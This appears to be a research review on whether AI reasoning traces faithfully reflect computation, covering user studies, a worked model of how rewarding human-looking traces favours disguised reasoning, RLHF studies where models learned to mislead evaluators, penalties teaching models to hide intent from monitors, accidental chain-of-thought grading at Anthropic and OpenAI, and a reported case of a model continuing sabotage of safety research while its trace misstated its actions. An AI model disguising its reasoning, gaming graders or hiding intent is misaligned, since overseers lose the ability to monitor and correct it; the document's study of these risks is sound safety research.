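The text may reveal so little about a step's importance because that importance depends on what the model would otherwise have written. If the model would have found the sign error in almost every continuation, the sentence where it does so scores near zero, even though the solution needs it. Du and colleagues accept that a logically necessary step can score zero. A judge that marked the necessary steps would therefore do badly on their test, as a reader who looked for the source of the 60 metres did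 on the deletion test.

### Judging the answer

Most users care more about whether to believe the answer than about which step mattered. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the Law School Admission Test, with an AI to consult. The AI answered five of the ten correctly. The researchers had preregistered their predictions, including that seeing either the AI's full reasoning trace or a summary of it would improve people's scores.

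| | Answer only | Summary with answer | Full trace before answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Neither prediction held. The summary raised trust but did not improve performance. People who saw full traces solved fewer problems but believed they had done as well as everyone else. In all three groups, people's estimates of their scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores.

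The result for summaries is more reliable, because GPT-5 supplied the answers whether or not people saw a summary. GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so Fernandes and colleagues used traces from gpt-oss-20b. They chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but the smaller model's traces may still have been harder to follow. People in the full-trace group also had to press a button to see the AI's answer. Their lower scores could therefore be due to the model or the button rather than the amount of reasoning shown.

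Kambhampati's laboratory tested people who were less able to check the answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw something different alongside the answer:

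| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The results for the one-sided explanation fit that conclusion, since it made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. But the full trace made people more likely to accept correct answers and hardly affected how often they accepted wrong ones. Giving arguments for and against an answer worked best at steering people away from wrong answers. However, each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a gap of 7 points could easily be chance.

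A written solution can also help people find its mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5 solutions in six formats, some with an error the researchers had inserted. Participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time with plain step-by-step reasoning, but only 57.1% of the time when the solution started with an explicit plan. Even so, 26% named the plan format their favourite overall, compared with 22% for plain steps.

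Lim and colleagues also report that participants saw errors in 19.2% of correct solutions in the planned format, compared with 7.7% for plain steps. These percentages would fit five and two false alarms out of about 26 solutions each, so the difference is weak evidence. The gap in finding real errors is too large to dismiss in the same way. Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format.

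### What people rate highly

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared the traces that readers prefer with those that best train a model. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to answer questions about which facts in a passage were true at the same time. They trained the models on four kinds of trace: R1's own, summaries of those, explanations written after the answer, and traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries and explanations.

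Training on R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. Models trained on the program's traces, which were verifiably correct, did worse than those trained on the summaries and explanations. The researchers then had 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, rate five examples on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings ranked the traces in nearly the opposite order. The program's traces averaged about 4.8 on questions about how easy the reasoning was to follow and how well it fitted the facts, while R1's averaged 3.4. Readers also found R1's traces much more mentally demanding.

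Usefulness to the model conflicts with readability for the user here. R1's traces are often very long. A student model that learns to write at length gets more passes to work on a problem, and it may also pick up habits such as checking a date twice, but a reader has to get through all of this to find the one or two facts that settle the question. A developer who chose training traces by these ratings would have picked the program's traces, which were among the least useful for training.

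This result comes from one kind of question and four small models, so the conflict may not occur elsewhere. Developers can also avoid it by training on R1's traces and showing users a summary, but users would then be reading text that the model didn't use to reach its answer.

The ratings are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Bhambri and colleagues included questions labeled as faithfulness, but these asked whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it agreed with the passage, which readers could check without knowing what had caused the answer. Another question asked whether the reasoning helped readers "understand why the model acted or concluded the way it did". The program's traces scored highest on this too, at 4.86, although no model had produced them.

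Palod and colleagues found the same thing with explanations written by a model. In 83.0% of cases, participants said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's actual trace. But DeepSeek V3 had written the explanations after R1 produced the answers. V3 could describe a plausible way to reach each answer, but it had no record of how R1 had done so. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Manasi Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw one response at a time trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with genuine ones.

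A high rating was also a weak guide to correctness. When participants found R1's trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of its answers. The published acceptance and error rates imply that about 55% of those answers were correct, compared with 44% when participants found the trace unhelpful. For the one-sided explanations, the figures are about 51% and 47%.

### Ratings as a training signal

Someone who rates a trace sees only the text. In the earlier example, one solver multiplied 17 by 24 and another recalled 408 and wrote out the same lines, so a rater could not tell which trace was faithful. Real traces do differ, so ratings could give some information about faithfulness. None of these studies measured how much, but in both studies from Kambhampati's laboratory, readers gave their highest ratings to texts that could not have recorded how the model reached its answer. If developers rewarded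 a model for such ratings, they would be rewarding plausibility and doing little or nothing to make its traces faithful.

Using an AI judge instead of a person doesn't solve this, since the judge also has only the text. Many researchers use language models to label reasoning steps or score them for training, but Du and colleagues' judges were poor at identifying the steps that mattered. The largest judge had 32 billion parameters, so a stronger one might do better.

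A model could win readers' approval by describing checks it never made, yet researchers sometimes present that approval as evidence that a model reasons well. *Think²* (2026) describes prompts that make a model plan, monitor and evaluate its work, following a cycle proposed by the psychologist Ann Brown. It reports three times as many successful self-corrections, which is evidence that the structure helps. It also reports that people preferred the resulting traces for their trustworthiness and "self-awareness", but that preference shows only how the traces come across to readers.

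These studies used school mathematics, logic puzzles and exam questions, and the participants were students or online recruits. The results may not apply to a specialist reading a long trace in their own field. Safety monitoring can also be easier, because an overseer looking for an openly stated plan to cheat only has to recognize it, without working out which sentence caused which.

Training might make people better readers. None of these studies gave people practice on traces whose important steps were already known, and a science degree or regular use of AI does not replace that practice. Fine-tuning gave the AI judges roughly this kind of practice. On traces with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps that the stronger judges ranked in their top 0.5% were important, close to the most that the noisy measurements allowed. On traces with correct answers, 8% to 16% of their top-ranked steps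 were important, when about 72% was achievable. For traces with correct answers, a trained reader with access to the model would probably learn more by choosing a few suspicious steps and having the model continue many times from before and after each one than by reading alone.

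## What happens when training rewards human-looking reasoning

A misleading trace can fool one reader, but training on readers' ratings changes what the model writes for everyone. A reward for appearance is any training signal that rises when a trace looks human or convincing, whether or not it is faithful. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language was a mild example. Stronger rewards of this kind could teach a model to describe human reasoning while still reaching its answers in some other way.

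The argument has three premises:

1. The reward depends on what the model writes, not on the computation behind it.
2. A model can make its trace look more human without changing that computation.
3. Training favours whichever change earns the reward at the lower cost.

If these are true, and disguising a method costs less than replacing it, training will produce the disguise.

Ratings satisfy the premise about what the reward depends on, because raters see only text. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 shows that a model can describe carrying a 1 without doing so. The premise that disguise is easier than changing the internal method is the least certain. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model produces during training, and the easiest change might never appear. But a model that has learned from so many human explanations could easily produce a human-style one on any attempt.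 Replacing a working internal method might take many coordinated changes to the parameters, and a half-finished replacement might solve fewer problems than the original. This is a reason to expect disguise to be easier, but it doesn't establish how hard disguise actually is.

### A worked example

Suppose a model can solve a certain kind of problem in two ways. A non-human method is right 95% of the time and a human method is right 80% of the time. Raters find an honest account of the non-human method strange and score it 0.3 out of 1, but they give any human-style account 0.9. The developer trains on

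$$R = \text{accuracy} + 0.5 \times \text{rating}$$

| What the model does | Accuracy | Rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human method, honest account | 0.95 | 0.3 | 1.10 |
| Human method, honest account | 0.80 | 0.9 | 1.25 |
| Non-human method, human-style account | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.40 |

The rating raises the human method, which the developer hoped for, above the honest non-human account, but the disguised version scores higher than both. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the average reward is 1.25. An algorithm like DeepSeek's, which compares each attempt with its group's average, would on balance make disguised attempts more likely and honest non-human ones less likely.

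Keeping up the disguise might reduce accuracy by some amount, $c$. The disguised version then earns $1.40 - c$, which beats the human method only if $c$ is below 0.15, the accuracy the model would lose by switching to the human method ($0.95 - 0.80$).

The developer can't fix this by giving the rating more weight. With a weight of $w$ instead of 0.5, disguise beats the human method when

$$0.95 - c + 0.9w > 0.80 + 0.9w$$

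and the weight cancels out. More weight only makes the honest non-human account less attractive, because disguise beats that account whenever $c < 0.6w$. A lower weight does help. At $w = 0.1$, a disguise that costs more than 0.06 loses to honesty, although the model then keeps its non-human method.

Multiplying accuracy by the rating doesn't help either. A wrong answer would then get no reward, however good its trace looked. But disguise would still score higher than the human method when $(0.95 - c) \times 0.9 > 0.80 \times 0.9$, which again means when $c$ is below 0.15.

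If raters recognized a share $d$ of the disguised accounts and scored those 0, a disguise that did not reduce accuracy would earn $1.40 - 0.45d$. It would earn less than the human method once raters caught more than a third of the disguises. So far, raters have not looked capable of this, since they scored explanations written by a different model above R1's own trace.

### When the model needs its trace

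The argument weakens when the model needs the trace to reach the answer. If the solver that multiplied 17 by 24 as a difference of squares can hold 420.25 and 12.25 in its activations, it can write out a long multiplication instead. If it has to write those numbers down, a human-style trace has no room for them. Suppose its accuracy then falls to 70%. The disguised method loses 0.25 in reward and gets 1.15, so the human method scores higher and the developer gets what they wanted.

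Models should therefore be most likely to disguise their reasoning on easy problems, the same kind on which Goodfire found R1 writing out deliberation after its answer was already predictable.

A model might get around the constraint by encoding its own reasoning in human-sounding sentences, though Levy and colleagues doubt that such a code would develop. More simply, the penalty for disguising its reasoning might shrink as models do more computation between tokens, for example from 0.25 in one model to 0.05 in its successor.

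### The human simulator

A similar argument predates reasoning models. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might tamper with a camera so that the diamond still appears on screen. The AI's internal state could contain information about the tampering, but people looking at the screen would see nothing wrong.

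The developers therefore train a reporter, an extra component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people think they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

- **The direct translator** puts what the AI has represented into human terms.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person watching the screen would conclude, and gives that as its answer. In the terms of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it gets the observations right and then fills in everything else as a human would.

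Suppose people correctly answered all 1,000 questions in the training set. Both reporters score 1,000, so the labels don't favour either one. If a tampered camera fooled the people on 20 of the questions, the mistaken labels favour the human simulator, which still scores 1,000 while the translator scores 980.

ARC's *ELK prize results* also considers cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. This could easily happen with an AI whose model of the world is very unlike ours. Translation would become harder as the two models diverged, while predicting a person's beliefs would stay about as hard. When ARC announced the original report, it described the core difficulty as learning how an AI's model of the world maps onto a human's.

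Rewarding traces for looking human gives a worse training signal than the one ARC worried about. ARC's reporter at least has to give answers that people believe are true. A rater who scores a trace on how human it looks doesn't check whether it is true, so an honest account of an unfamiliar method gets a lower score even when the rater has no reason to doubt it.

ARC discusses detecting human simulators by comparing a reporter with a model known to predict human behaviour, since a human simulator should do similar computations to that model. A developer aiming for human-like reasoning would have trouble using this test, because a model that really reasoned like a person might also fail it.

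ARC wanted a solution that would work in the worst case, so it considered a training method inadequate if it could describe any plausible situation in which the method failed. The report therefore shows that training could produce a human simulator, but does not estimate how often it would.

### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model for human approval makes it better at convincing people than at being correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict people's ratings, then trains the language model to raise the predicted rating. The researchers used two 7-billion-parameter models, one that answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and another that wrote short programs.

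For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbots and a task-specific one trained on evaluations of answers and arguments. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. The test-based reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgments, close to the 0.63 correlation among the evaluators themselves.

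The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge outputs from before and after this training. The readers had 3 minutes for each answer, and the students had 10 minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
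| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. After training, the reading model made up more believable evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, whereas the untrained version sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow. One of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, was easier to read, and had an error that was easy to find.

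When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain why models mislead people.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was correct. The model being trained saw only the opening of the passage, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to determine the answer in about 88% of cases. Since the model could rarely work out the right answer, it could learn little except how to persuade.

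Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward and gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or test the task-specific reward.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information because real evaluators lack the time to check long texts. Many evaluators do lack that time, but this doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model being trained. The two results fit the premise about effort. The model learned to persuade when it had no way to find the correct answer, and learned to answer correctly once it had the passage and the other changes were in place.

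The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short in training, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect, but they didn't rerun that experiment.

Wen's experiments show that rewarding approval can change text that people judge, but neither experiment tested reasoning traces. In the reading task, the model gave its answer first and then argued for it, and in the programming task, the programs were themselves the answers. Extending the results to traces is an inference, although a reasonable one where raters judge traces in the same way.

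### A reward for sounding human

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot, based on the model Qwen3-32B, to talk more like a person by rewarding human-likeness directly. A judge decided whether a human or a machine had written each reply, and the chatbot earned a point for every "human" verdict.

The first judges were existing language models. The reward kept rising while the replies became stranger. One passage, in translation, ended "you, my hero, you, my light, you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it human with a confidence of 95. Its explanation described the repetition and fragmentation as typical of someone overcome by emotion and treated these imperfections as evidence of authenticity.

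Zhang and colleagues then trained their own judges and tested them on ordinary examples and on a set of these strange replies:

| Judge | Ordinary examples | Strange replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge, sees only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, sees the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

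The judge given only the reply had clearly the best figures, but when the researchers used it as a reward, the chatbot learned to produce natural-sounding sentences that ignored the logic of the conversation. The only judge they considered usable was the one given the whole conversation, although it detected fewer than a third of the strange replies.

The judge that saw only the reply had learned to recognize old tricks, but reinforcement learning produced new ones, so its accuracy on a fixed set of examples poorly predicted how reliable it would be during training. The same thing happened with the reward model for empathy. It scored 98% on held-out comparisons, but training against it made the chatbot write longer and longer replies until they reached the maximum length, because the better replies in the reward model's training data had usually been longer. Models distilled from R1 also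 learned to write long responses like R1's without learning which problems needed them.

Comparing the chatbot's empathetic replies with a good reference answer delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000 but didn't prevent it.

*Echo-N1* studied conversation, where sounding human was the goal and the model had no hidden method to disguise, so it directly shows only that a model can exploit a judge of human-likeness. A judge of human-like reasoning traces would face the same problem, and context might be harder to use. The judge that worked in *Echo-N1* could check whether a reply made sense given what the user had said. A judge of traces would need to compare the trace with the model's computation to make the same kind of check.

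### Rewards that never touch the trace

Penalizing traces that look bad, instead of rewarding those that look good, may not avoid the problem. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that such penalties can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues the bad behaviour.

The more cautious policy is to reward only the answer, not the reasoning trace, but even this can change the trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) describes two ways this happens.

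The same parameters produce the reasoning trace and the answer. A model that learns to keep suspicious material out of its answers may therefore start to keep it out of its traces too, even though no reward depended on the traces.

The other route is through the trace's effect on the answer. Suppose a model sometimes takes a forbidden shortcut, and a scorer that sees only the answer deducts a point whenever that answer looks suspicious. The answer looks suspicious 60% of the time when the trace openly discusses the shortcut and 20% of the time when it doesn't mention it, so traces that discuss the shortcut lose 0.6 points on average and the others lose 0.2. If there are equal numbers of each, the group's average loss is 0.4. Training adjusts the trace along with the answer, so it makes the traces that don't mention the shortcut more likely, because they lose less than the average.

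The paper also reports that countering these two effects gave a better balance between monitorability and performance than ordinary training did. This indirect pressure weakens Korbak and colleagues' hope that rewarding final answers leaves traces informative. It can be hard to notice because the reward does not directly score the trace.

Even if a developer rewards only a model's answers for sounding human, its reasoning traces could come to look human too. A model that learned to give users friendly, orderly explanations might write its traces in the same manner.

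### Traces exposed to the reward at Anthropic

Training can also accidentally reward how a trace looks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it chose not to release generally. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's traces to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems.

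The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research. A separate error had already exposed Opus 4.6's traces in fewer than 0.01% of samples, near the end of its training. Redwood thinks Anthropic could have found the larger error by inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received.

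Exposure doesn't necessarily mean that the traces affected the reward. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right totals gives the same score whatever the trace contains, but a language model that grades the whole attempt may well give a lower score to a trace in which the model admits to cheating. Redwood suggests testing this directly by changing only the trace and seeing whether the reward changes.

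It is unclear how much the exposure altered Mythos Preview's traces. Several findings show a gap between what the model wrote and what it did or represented internally. In one test from the model's system card, Anthropic started the model partway through an attempt to undermine safety research. The later of two versions continued the attempt in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its output was inconsistent with its trace 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6.

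The error that exposed the traces also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but their rates were low compared with Mythos Preview's 65%. Unless the error affected them much less, something else about Mythos Preview must explain most of the difference. The two lower rates are also less certain because they cover only the few cases in which those models continued the attempt.

Anthropic's researchers also used interpretability tools to look for thoughts that the model didn't write down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, these tools indicated that the model suspected it was being tested, though this suspicion didn't appear in its trace. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic found signs of unwritten reasoning about how a grader would score the work. A model trained without the error might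 have done the same, because recognizing a test may take so little computation that the model doesn't need to write anything down.

A test for hidden codes was more reassuring. Anthropic fine-tuned the base model on a small number of Mythos Preview's own traces and, separately, on paraphrases of those traces. Paraphrasing would mostly have removed any code that relied on particular words or punctuation. The two resulting models performed about equally well on mathematics, so the useful content of the traces was probably in their ordinary meaning. This test can't detect an intention that the model left out of its traces, because the paraphrases would omit it too.

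In Redwood's post, one author guesses that Anthropic's models put considerably less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do. He attributes this largely to training that in effect shapes the trace, but doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. He points out that Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer, where rewards do apply, and may not distinguish sharply between the answer and the trace. This is close to the carry-over from answers to traces that *Output Supervision* describes, but it is still a guess.

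### Evidence that would count against the worry

The most direct test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, rewarding one only for correct answers and the other also for traces rated as human-looking. Researchers would then plant hints in the questions and alter lines of the traces, as they have done with existing models. If the second copy acknowledged as many hints as the first, and its answers depended as much on its traces, then rewarding human-looking traces would not have done the predicted damage.

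Researchers could also estimate how much accuracy a model loses by disguising its reasoning, by requiring a model with a non-human method to write human-style traces. In the worked example, a drop of more than 15 points would make disguise a losing strategy. A drop that large in one model would be reassuring only about that model, since the loss could shrink as models do more work between tokens. Large drops across several generations of models would be much stronger evidence.

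Testing the raters would take fewer resources. Researchers could mix genuine traces with accounts known to be false, such as human-style explanations attached to answers a model reached another way, and measure how many of the false ones raters reject. They would need to repeat the test after training on those raters' scores, because *Echo-N1* reports that a judge that recognized nine in ten of the old tricks still failed against new ones.

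Rewarding human-style accounts might also change the method the model uses. To check, researchers could reward a model similar to Claude for human-style working, then trace its features as it adds the same two numbers, 36 and 59. If they found a feature for the carried 1, and switching it off made the model answer 85 instead of 95, the training would have produced the human procedure as well as the description of it.

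## Training targets other than resemblance to people

A developer who doesn't want to reward reasoning traces for looking human can leave them out of the reward. The developer can also reward explanations for properties that can be tested, such as whether they let a reader predict the model's behaviour, agree with measurements of its activations, or pass a checker. Style alone is less likely to pass these tests, but a model may still pass them without describing how it reached its answer.

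### Unrewarded traces and separate explanations

Under the first approach, the model reasons in whatever words help it and then writes a separate explanation for the user. Readers' ratings affect only the explanation. DeepSeek did something similar when it based R1's helpfulness reward on the final summary.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines also recommend penalizing attempts to hack the training environment. Even if the grader sees only the model's actions, such a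 penalty could still affect its reasoning, as penalties on answers can.

Keeping traces hidden from graders has also proved difficult in practice. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen them for several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found that seeing the trace had no measurable effect on the graders' rewards, and that the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

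Redwood's reviewer agreed that this makes a large effect unlikely but pointed out that a small one could have gone unnoticed. Suppose the model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader gave lower scores only to those. That would be

$$1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 0.0015\%$$

of attempts, or 15 in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). A general monitorability score might not change, yet the model could still learn to stop mentioning such aims if the training run was large enough. The reviewer put the chance that the error had suppressed anything of this kind at about 3%. He thought that leakage from rewarded outputs, or fine-tuning on text from earlier models with uninformative traces, could easily matter more.

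A trace can also become less informative for reasons unrelated to grading. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) studied two indicators of this: how well a model solves problems without a trace, and how well it can control what it writes in one. Models that predicted text better after pretraining could do more without a trace, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-written training data could increase control over the trace. The researchers call these indicators imperfect but expect traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it measures monitorability during training and before deployment, which could reveal a decline but wouldn't reverse it.

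If readers' ratings determine the reward for the separate explanation, training still rewards appearance, but in the explanation instead of the trace. Readers found explanations that DeepSeek V3 wrote afterwards more helpful for understanding R1's answers than R1's own traces.

A developer could instead reward the explanation for agreeing with the trace. But if one model writes both, it might earn that reward by producing traces that are easier to summarize, so training would again influence the trace. Having a second model write the explanation would avoid this, because training would change only that model's parameters. The explanation would still omit whatever the trace omits. If a professor's opinion determined R1's answer but the trace leaves that out, a faithful summary will leave it out too.

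### Explanations that predict behaviour

An explanation could also earn a reward by helping a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used another language model, called the simulator, as the reader. Suppose a question with two options includes the claim that a Stanford professor favours A, and the model answers A. The training works as follows:

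1. The researchers remove the professor's opinion and ask the question again. This time the model answers B.
2. The simulator reads the original question, trace and answer, and predicts what the model would say without the professor's opinion. If the trace argues for A on its merits, the simulator will probably predict A. That is wrong, so the trace counts as unfaithful.
3. The model rewrites its trace to admit that the opinion changed its answer. It gets up to ten attempts to write a version from which the simulator correctly predicts B.
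4. Training makes the successful version more probable and the original trace less probable. The researchers then repeat the process for up to six rounds.

Apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, training lowers

$$-R\left[\log p(\text{faithful trace}) + 0.4\log\bigl(1-p(\text{unfaithful trace})\bigr)\right]$$

where each $p$ is the model's probability of writing that trace and its answer. The weight $R$ depends on whether the trace helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone. The model can go on deferring to professors, as long as its trace makes this clear. If it claims to have followed the professor when the opinion made no difference, the simulator will wrongly expect a different answer, and that trace will count as unfaithful too.

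Hase and Potts measured success on planted hints by

$$\sqrt{\text{influenced answers detected} \times \text{uninfluenced answers recognized}}$$

where both terms are rates. Hints changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers on one set of training questions. A simulator that always predicted no change would be right 65% of the time there, but it would score zero on this measure because it would detect no influence.

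On four datasets, training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 points. On the one that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and Potts report that the share of influenced answers detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Those rates imply that the score rose by more than 50 points, so the published figures don't quite agree, but the improvement is large either way. Instructing a model to be faithful worked much less well, and raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort made little difference.

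In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut after her husband had said he was saving it, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her without mentioning that her opinion had influenced it. After training, the model called the act inconsiderate in its trace and said it would normally answer "yes", but then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." When the question didn't include the user's opinion, the model did answer "yes".

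Rewriting traces also worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward. It reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten, and it scored 81% on new kinds of hint, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning. Rewriting made traces more faithful without making them longer. The average trace went from 137 words to 133, whereas reinforcement learning lengthened it to 187.

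The training carried over to other datasets and to new hints in favour of an answer, but hardly at all to hints against one, such as a note in the question labelling an option "INCORRECT". The score for hints against an answer rose only from 53% to 57%. The model may have learned to report hints in favour of an answer without learning to report influences in general.

Gains were also small, averaging about 2 points, when the altered question was a new one on the same topic, such as which item is least likely instead of most likely. On two of the four datasets, the gains came from changes in the model's answers, not from more informative traces. The simulator had become better at predicting the model even without seeing its trace.

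A model can game the reward by giving the same answer to every version of a question, because its answers are then easy to predict regardless of what its trace contains. More predictable answers may help users, but they aren't evidence of a more faithful trace. Hase and Potts's comparison with a simulator that sees only the answer can detect this kind of gaming, so a developer would need to repeat it throughout training.

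A trace can also predict behaviour while misdescribing the computation, much like Claude's account of carrying a 1. A model could even list the answers it would give to likely alterations without explaining any of them. Such a list might still be useful for monitoring if it covered the cases an overseer cared about, but the model could learn to list only the alterations used in training.

Counterfactual Simulation Training also conflicts with OpenAI's guideline, since the training signal depends on what the trace contains. A developer could leave the trace unrewarded and apply the method to the separate explanation instead. Hase and Potts's main experiments trained the trace itself, so they don't show how well this would work.

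### Reports of measured facts

Researchers can judge a model's explanation by comparing it with facts they already know about the model, instead of asking whether it helps a reader. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to report the preferences behind their choices, for example between hypothetical condos. The researchers knew how much weight a model gave to each feature of an option, so they could score its reports for accuracy. Hase and Potts point out that this method requires researchers to know the model's preferences already, which they don't for most of its behaviour.

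In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a model, then fine-tuned a copy of it to state the results in words. For comparison, they fine-tuned other models to explain the original model.

In one task, the target model completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether its answer changed, for instance from France to Italy. In another, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and recorded whether removing it changed the answer. The explainer had to predict both whether the answer changed and what it became:

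| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Fully correct about replaced activations | Fully correct about hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without fine-tuning, Qwen predicted that a hint mattered only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it mattered in about half. Fine-tuning made a large difference, and it helped more when the explainer started as a copy of the target. Li and colleagues attribute the copy's advantage to "privileged access", meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than other models can.

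The hint task doesn't necessarily require such access. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without a hint by working through the question the same way. Llama might do worse because it has learned different facts, even if neither model can inspect its own computation. People can also predict how they would answer a question without knowing how their memory retrieves the answer.

A third task comes closer to describing internals. The explainer received a feature, a pattern of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B, and had to describe the kind of text that produces it, such as names of cities. A language model then scored the description against a reference, with 100 as a perfect score. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, scored 77.0, so Llama-3.1-8B had no advantage over a closely related model in explaining its own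 features. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. Li and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how similar the models' activations are, which is a simpler explanation than self-knowledge.

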